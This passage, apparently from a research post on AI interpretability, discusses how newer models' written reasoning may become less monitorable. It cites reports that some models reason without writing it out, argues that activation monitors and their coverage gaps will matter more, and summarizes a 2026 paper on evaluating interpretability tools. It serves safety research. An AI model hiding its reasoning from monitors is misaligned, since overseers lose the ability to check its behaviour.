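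The problem is urgent partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more reasoning happens only in activations, monitors that read activations will matter more, and so will the gaps in what they cover.

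In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks ways to judge whether its findings lead to better decisions. They want researchers to compare new tools with simple alternatives, and note that prompting and further training often control language models better than interpretability methods do. A suitable test for methods that start without labels would be whether they find real failures that both a probe trained on labels and a monitor reading the text miss.
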